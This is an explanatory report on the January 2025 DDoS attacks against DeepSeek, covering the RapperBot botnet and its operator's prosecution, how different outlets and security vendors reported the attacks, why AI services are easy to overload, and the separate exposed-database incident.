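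RapperBot was a small business with a powerful botnet. Foltz said he split the profits equally with a partner he knew only as "Slaykings". According to CyberInsider, they had about a dozen paying clients, each with access to roughly 10,000 to 30,000 devices. KrebsOnSecurity reported that most clients could attack for no more than 60 seconds at a time, while a few who paid well could run longer and larger attacks. The operators set no time limit for themselves. XLab did not publish how long the attacks on DeepSeek lasted. If the same rules applied in January, a long RapperBot attack would point to a high-paying client or the operators.

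RapperBot's clients often attacked for money, and Chinese targets were common. Between April and August 2025, China had more victims than any other country, followed by Japan and the United States. Foltz acknowledged under questioning that some of the more lucrative attacks were on Chinese gambling websites, according to Antoniuk's *Feds charge alleged administrator of 'sophisticated' Rapper Bot botnet* (2025). ITPro's *US authorities just took down 'one of the most powerful DDoS botnets'* (2025) instead describes Chinese gambling operations as customers that extorted others. This is probably a misreading, because KrebsOnSecurity's summary of the complaint is most naturally read as calling them victims of extortion, and Antoniuk's account explicitly identifies them as targets.

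This suggests a plausible non-political explanation for the attack on DeepSeek. A client who extorted Chinese gambling sites might have tried the same with a Chinese company that was suddenly famous and struggling to stay online. There is no direct evidence for this either, and none of these accounts mentions a ransom demand to DeepSeek. They also don't rule out a political customer. In DefenseScoop's *'Rapper Bot' hit the Pentagon in at least 3 cyberattacks* (2025), an American official said that the targets depended on the customer, and that some attacks were random while others were "very targeted, and matching with other stuff that's going on around the world".

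The prosecution has not established that RapperBot attacked DeepSeek. The Hacker News' *RapperBot Botnet* (2025) mentions DeepSeek as an earlier target, but only as background and without citing the complaint. Prosecutors did not name DeepSeek in their press release, and the detailed accounts of the complaint by KrebsOnSecurity, CyberScoop, DefenseScoop, CyberInsider and Antoniuk do not mention it. The complaint could still name DeepSeek, although reporters would probably have mentioned such a famous victim. The main evidence for RapperBot's involvement therefore remains XLab's monitoring.

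The American attack data also start only in April 2025, after the January attacks on DeepSeek. From then on, prosecutors counted more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims, using data from partner companies. The botnet's own records of users and attacks would have been more useful, but Foltz admitted wiping them about once a week. For earlier attacks, investigators had to rely at least partly on public reports. DefenseScoop quotes their affidavit as saying that outages at a large American social media company in March 2025 "have been publicly associated with Rapper Bot", but officials would not confirm the link. The available data therefore cannot show who ordered an attack on DeepSeek in January. Foltz also gave investigators chat logs, which might go back further, but the passages that KrebsOnSecurity and CyberInsider quote do not mention DeepSeek.

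On 21 August 2026, prosecutors and Foltz reached a plea agreement, according to the Oregon news outlet Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026). Foltz agreed to plead guilty to the single charge, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The agreement covers Foltz's work on RapperBot from about 1 January 2021 to early August 2025, a period that includes the attack on DeepSeek. Foltz had not yet entered the plea before a judge, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a hearing or sentence since. Prosecutors have also revealed nothing about who ran or hired HailBot.

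## How the attacks were reported and what they meant for keeping AI services online

The first reporters to cover the attacks had little evidence. AP's *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek says it was hit with 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025) relied on DeepSeek's own notice. Chinese security companies released technical details over the following days, and what readers learned about the attackers depended largely on which company a reporter used as a source.

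### What each outlet relied on

XLab was the only technical source for the Global Times story of 29 January, whose headline mentioned US IP addresses. XLab had named four other main source countries, including China, so the headline was accurate but selective. According to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV went further and traced the whole attack to the United States. XLab had traced only the password guessing entirely to the United States, and half of the addresses used for it were VPN exits. BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* reported the claim about US addresses but added that the BBC could not verify it.

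XLab's experts also told Global Times that the case belonged with earlier attacks on the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The technical link is weak, since XLab found that a botnet called AISURU had taken part in attacks on the game's distribution platform but named two others, HailBot and RapperBot, in the DeepSeek case at the end of January.

In early February, the Chinese-language edition of Global Times interviewed experts from 360, Antiy and XLab. It said several Chinese security companies had published reports on the attacks, but it did not mention NSFOCUS. Little Chinese coverage cites NSFOCUS. One exception is Alibaba Cloud Native's *How DeepSeek's Attack Highlights the Need for Robust Cloud‑Native Security Observability*, which is mainly a guide to Alibaba's own security services.

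NSFOCUS got more English-language coverage. TechTarget (2025) reported the start times, methods and country shares that NSFOCUS gave for the attacks, and quoted at length its conclusion about a professional team. TechTarget noted that NSFOCUS sells DDoS protection and left out the company's remarks about geopolitical competition. It asked NSFOCUS and DeepSeek for comment, but neither replied. The article includes no outside expert's assessment of whether the findings supported the conclusion.

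Other DDoS protection vendors repeated NSFOCUS's interpretation. FastNetMon's *DeepSeek DDoS Attacks Explained* (2025) described the attacks as apparently "highly coordinated and strategically executed". Radware's *The Global AI Race* quoted NSFOCUS's conclusion without questioning it, but offered an ordinary explanation for the password guessing. When a service limits new registrations, existing accounts become more valuable on underground markets, so criminals try harder to steal them. The guessing did begin soon after DeepSeek restricted registrations.

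### Attack, demand or both

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) gave both explanations in its headline. Some security experts thought demand alone might explain the problems. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace told Information Security Buzz that DeepSeek had most likely suffered the "Slashdot effect", named after a technology news site whose links used to send small websites more visitors than they could handle. But he also thought opportunistic attackers might have exploited weaknesses in such a new platform.

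Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, was more suspicious of DeepSeek's account. He thought DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its real users and presented the outage as a cyberattack (Snider, 2025, *China's DeepSeek Suspects Cyberattack as Chatbot Prompts Security Concerns*). He also said a formal investigation report would probably bring clarity (Raywood, *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch*), but DeepSeek does not appear to have published one.

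Lewis and Kolochenko commented before NSFOCUS published its analysis, and neither cited any traffic data. The later accounts from NSFOCUS, XLab and 360 make it hard to deny that there was an attack, but they do not show how much of the outage it caused.

Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, combined the two explanations. He told Global Times' Chinese-language edition that DeepSeek's servers were already under constant heavy load from growth in users and API calls. He said the DDoS attacks then made responses much slower, triggered automatic limits on the API and crashed groups of servers.

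Xiao gave no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. In a simple model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and one server handles them in turn:

average response time = 1 ÷ (requests the server can handle per second − requests arriving per second)

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second. With 500 real requests a second, the average response takes 2 milliseconds, and an attack that adds 90 requests a second raises this to only 2.4 milliseconds. With 900 real requests a second, the average is 10 milliseconds, and the same attack raises it to 100 milliseconds. If the attacker adds ten more requests a second, the queue grows without limit. A chatbot is slower and more complicated, but its delays also rise steeply near full capacity. An attack too small to notice in December could therefore have combined with the higher demand in late January to stop the service, even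 though neither would have done so alone.

This fits the HTTP proxy attacks better than the reflection attacks NSFOCUS recorded, which did not coincide with either outage on 27 January. DeepSeek could settle much of the dispute by publishing four kinds of data from those days:

| Data | If reflection was the main cause | If HTTP proxy attacks were | If real demand was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the incoming line | Line full of replies DeepSeek never requested | Line probably has room to spare | Line probably has room to spare |
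| Load on the processors running the model | Low, because real requests can't get through | Low, if the flood only reaches web pages or the login | At or near the maximum |
| Behaviour of users | Few people can connect | Many requests, few completed conversations | Many accounts holding normal conversations |
| Traffic after the change of address | Drops until attackers target the new address | Drops only if attackers had used the old address directly | Returns as users' devices look up the new address |

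FastNetMon noted on 5 February that the chatbot's web search was still offline, a week after the HTTP proxy attacks peaked. This slow recovery suggests that DeepSeek was short of capacity, although Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of XLab's parent company, told Global Times' Chinese-language edition later that month that the attacks had weakened but not stopped. Another botnet, moobot, had briefly joined in on 10 February, without any real effect.

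### Why AI services are easy to overload

Security specialists usually try to protect the confidentiality of data, its integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and the availability of the service. Erich Kron of the security training company KnowBe4 told Information Security Buzz that most people think of data breaches first, but losing availability can be just as crippling.

A service is especially hard to keep online when each request takes a lot of computation. A web server can send the same stored page to thousands of visitors with little computation, but a language model has to compute each answer separately, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for every token. At roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a 1,000-token answer takes about 74 trillion operations. R1 also writes out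 its reasoning before it answers, so a one-line question can produce thousands of tokens. An attacker can therefore create a large load with small requests, as in a reflection attack.

Global Times' Chinese-language edition described open APIs as a possible "black hole" for computing power. An API is convenient for attackers because programs can send it requests far faster than a person can type. Providers normally require a key linked to a paying account, so sending many requests that need a lot of computing power would cost the attacker money unless the key was stolen.

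Criminals steal these keys, usually to use the models rather than to shut them down. NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* describes research by the security company Sysdig on criminals who resell access to other people's accounts. One of the tools used for this supported R1 the day after its release. Sysdig counted more than 2 billion tokens of illegal use across the models it examined, and some victims' bills reached $100,000 a day. These thieves need the service to stay online, so their activity is not evidence that attackers are deliberately exhausting AI providers' computing power. But because keys can be stolen, requiring one is weak protection against an attacker who wants to do that.

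Providers can limit how many requests each account sends, cap the length of answers, or refuse new users, but all of these measures also affect real customers. DeepSeek's limit on registrations kept out new users just as the app reached the top of the American chart. Xiao recommended spreading a service across several regions, filtering traffic and adding servers automatically when load rises. Adding servers costs an AI company more than it costs an ordinary website, because AI servers need specialised processors.

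### Depending on one provider

An outage at an AI provider could also interrupt the core business of companies that use its models, according to a report by Huawei, the security arms of Chinese telecommunications carriers and others, which Zhao (2025) summarised in *2024年全球DDoS攻击态势分析*. The report describes large models as a new target for DDoS attacks, but the summary gives no number of attacks on AI services. The four most attacked sectors in China were media and internet, government and public services, finance, and education.

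Anyone could download R1, so other companies could host it. By early February, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others were offering DeepSeek's models on their own cloud platforms, and developers could switch to one of these while DeepSeek's API was failing. When a company keeps its models private, its customers can only switch to a different model or to another platform that the company has licensed, if there is one.

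Running a downloaded model privately creates other risks. In February 2025, Qi said that nine in ten active servers running DeepSeek's and similar models had no security measures. Anyone could use these servers without logging in, or even delete the models on them. Qi's company sells security products and so benefits from publicising the problem, but the risk he described is real. A business that moved to its own server to avoid DeepSeek's outages could easily have ended up with a less reliable service.

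### The exposed database

While DeepSeek was struggling to stay online, the American cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could access one of its databases without a password. Wiz first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public subdomains, which looked harmless. It then checked less common ports and found the database within minutes. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly secured it.

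This was a failure of confidentiality and required no attack traffic. Fortune (2025) reported it on 31 January, the day NSFOCUS published its analysis, so the leak and the attacks became part of the same news story, although there is no known connection between them. ANY.RUN's *Cyber Attacks on DeepSeek AI* (2025) considered the leak probably unrelated to the attacks, and Xiao said there was not enough information to tell whether the DDoS attacks had served as cover for an intrusion.

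An outsider could also have caused an outage through the database, since Wiz found that it was possible to take full control of it. The database's logs began on 6 January and recorded times, the names of internal API services and where requests came from, so DeepSeek probably had at least some of the data needed to tell an attack from a rush of users.

### How NSFOCUS used the case later

NSFOCUS published six posts about DeepSeek between 31 January and 10 March 2025. The second, *Insights from the DeepSeek Malicious Software Package Incident* (2025), claimed that "most attacks" on DeepSeek came from US IP addresses, although the US share in the January analysis was only 20%. NSFOCUS may have meant a different set of attacks, but the post gave no new figures, and the only source on the attacks in its reference list is the January analysis.

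That post described two malicious software packages that used DeepSeek's name to trick developers into installing them, then stole passwords and keys from their computers. NSFOCUS presented the packages as part of a contest in which countries use cyberattacks to suppress one another's companies. But a thief seeking to profit from a famous name would have done the same thing, and the direct victims were developers, not DeepSeek.

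On 19 February, NSFOCUS used the attacks to introduce its AI-Scan product, in a post also published as Security Boulevard's *Hidden Dangers of Security Threats in the Tide of DeepSeek*. AI-Scan tests models for problems such as leaked data, harmful answers and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safety rules). These are real risks, but the post describes no protection against DDoS attacks. The March post on data leaks, which covers the Wiz finding, ends by promoting another product, Fusion.

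NSFOCUS's later statements about the botnets also need checking. It reported 139,405 connection requests on RapperBot's busiest day, but ANY.RUN had published the same number in February 2025 for a test that ran one RapperBot sample on an isolated machine for less than three minutes. A coincidence is very unlikely, so NSFOCUS's figure probably comes from that test rather than from the attack on DeepSeek, which would explain why it is so low for a full day. In November 2025, NSFOCUS also claimed that its laboratory had been the first to name HailBot and RapperBot, but XLab credits China's national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, with naming RapperBot in July 2022.

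NSFOCUS returned to the case on 13 May 2026, when it announced its *2025 Global DDoS Landscape Report*. The announcement describes APIs as a primary target and gives DeepSeek as the key example, adding that the attackers struck "during peak user hours". The January analysis contains no data on when people used DeepSeek. The claim that attackers targeted the API is also uncertain, because the API probably shared its address with the main website. The announcement does not give the number of attacks on APIs, so its only evidence for a general trend is this doubtful case.

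### Attacks on AI services since then

Cloudflare has better evidence that attackers target AI companies. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) found that malicious web traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025. The total number of such attacks on all Cloudflare's customers fell by 41% that quarter, so the rise was not part of a general increase. But 347% is the largest monthly jump they saw, and they did not publish the amount of traffic behind it, so a few large attacks could have caused it.

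In July 2026, XLab found a botnet called NadMesh that targets AI infrastructure. It scans more than 90 of cloud providers' address ranges and has over 20 ways to break into servers, some of which exploit the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. NadMesh also finds AI services through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and collects passwords and keys. XLab describes it as a tool for taking over servers and stealing from them, not for DDoS attacks. It is most relevant to the unprotected private servers Qi had warned about, whose owners could lose data and computing power.

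Cloudflare's report on the third quarter of 2026 shows how quickly online services now have to respond to attacks, though it does not single out AI companies. Of the 18.2 million attacks on network capacity that Cloudflare blocked, 96% ended within ten minutes. Changing its IP address in January 2025 may have helped DeepSeek against attacks that lasted half an hour or more and kept coming back, but most attacks in 2026 would end before engineers had decided what to do.
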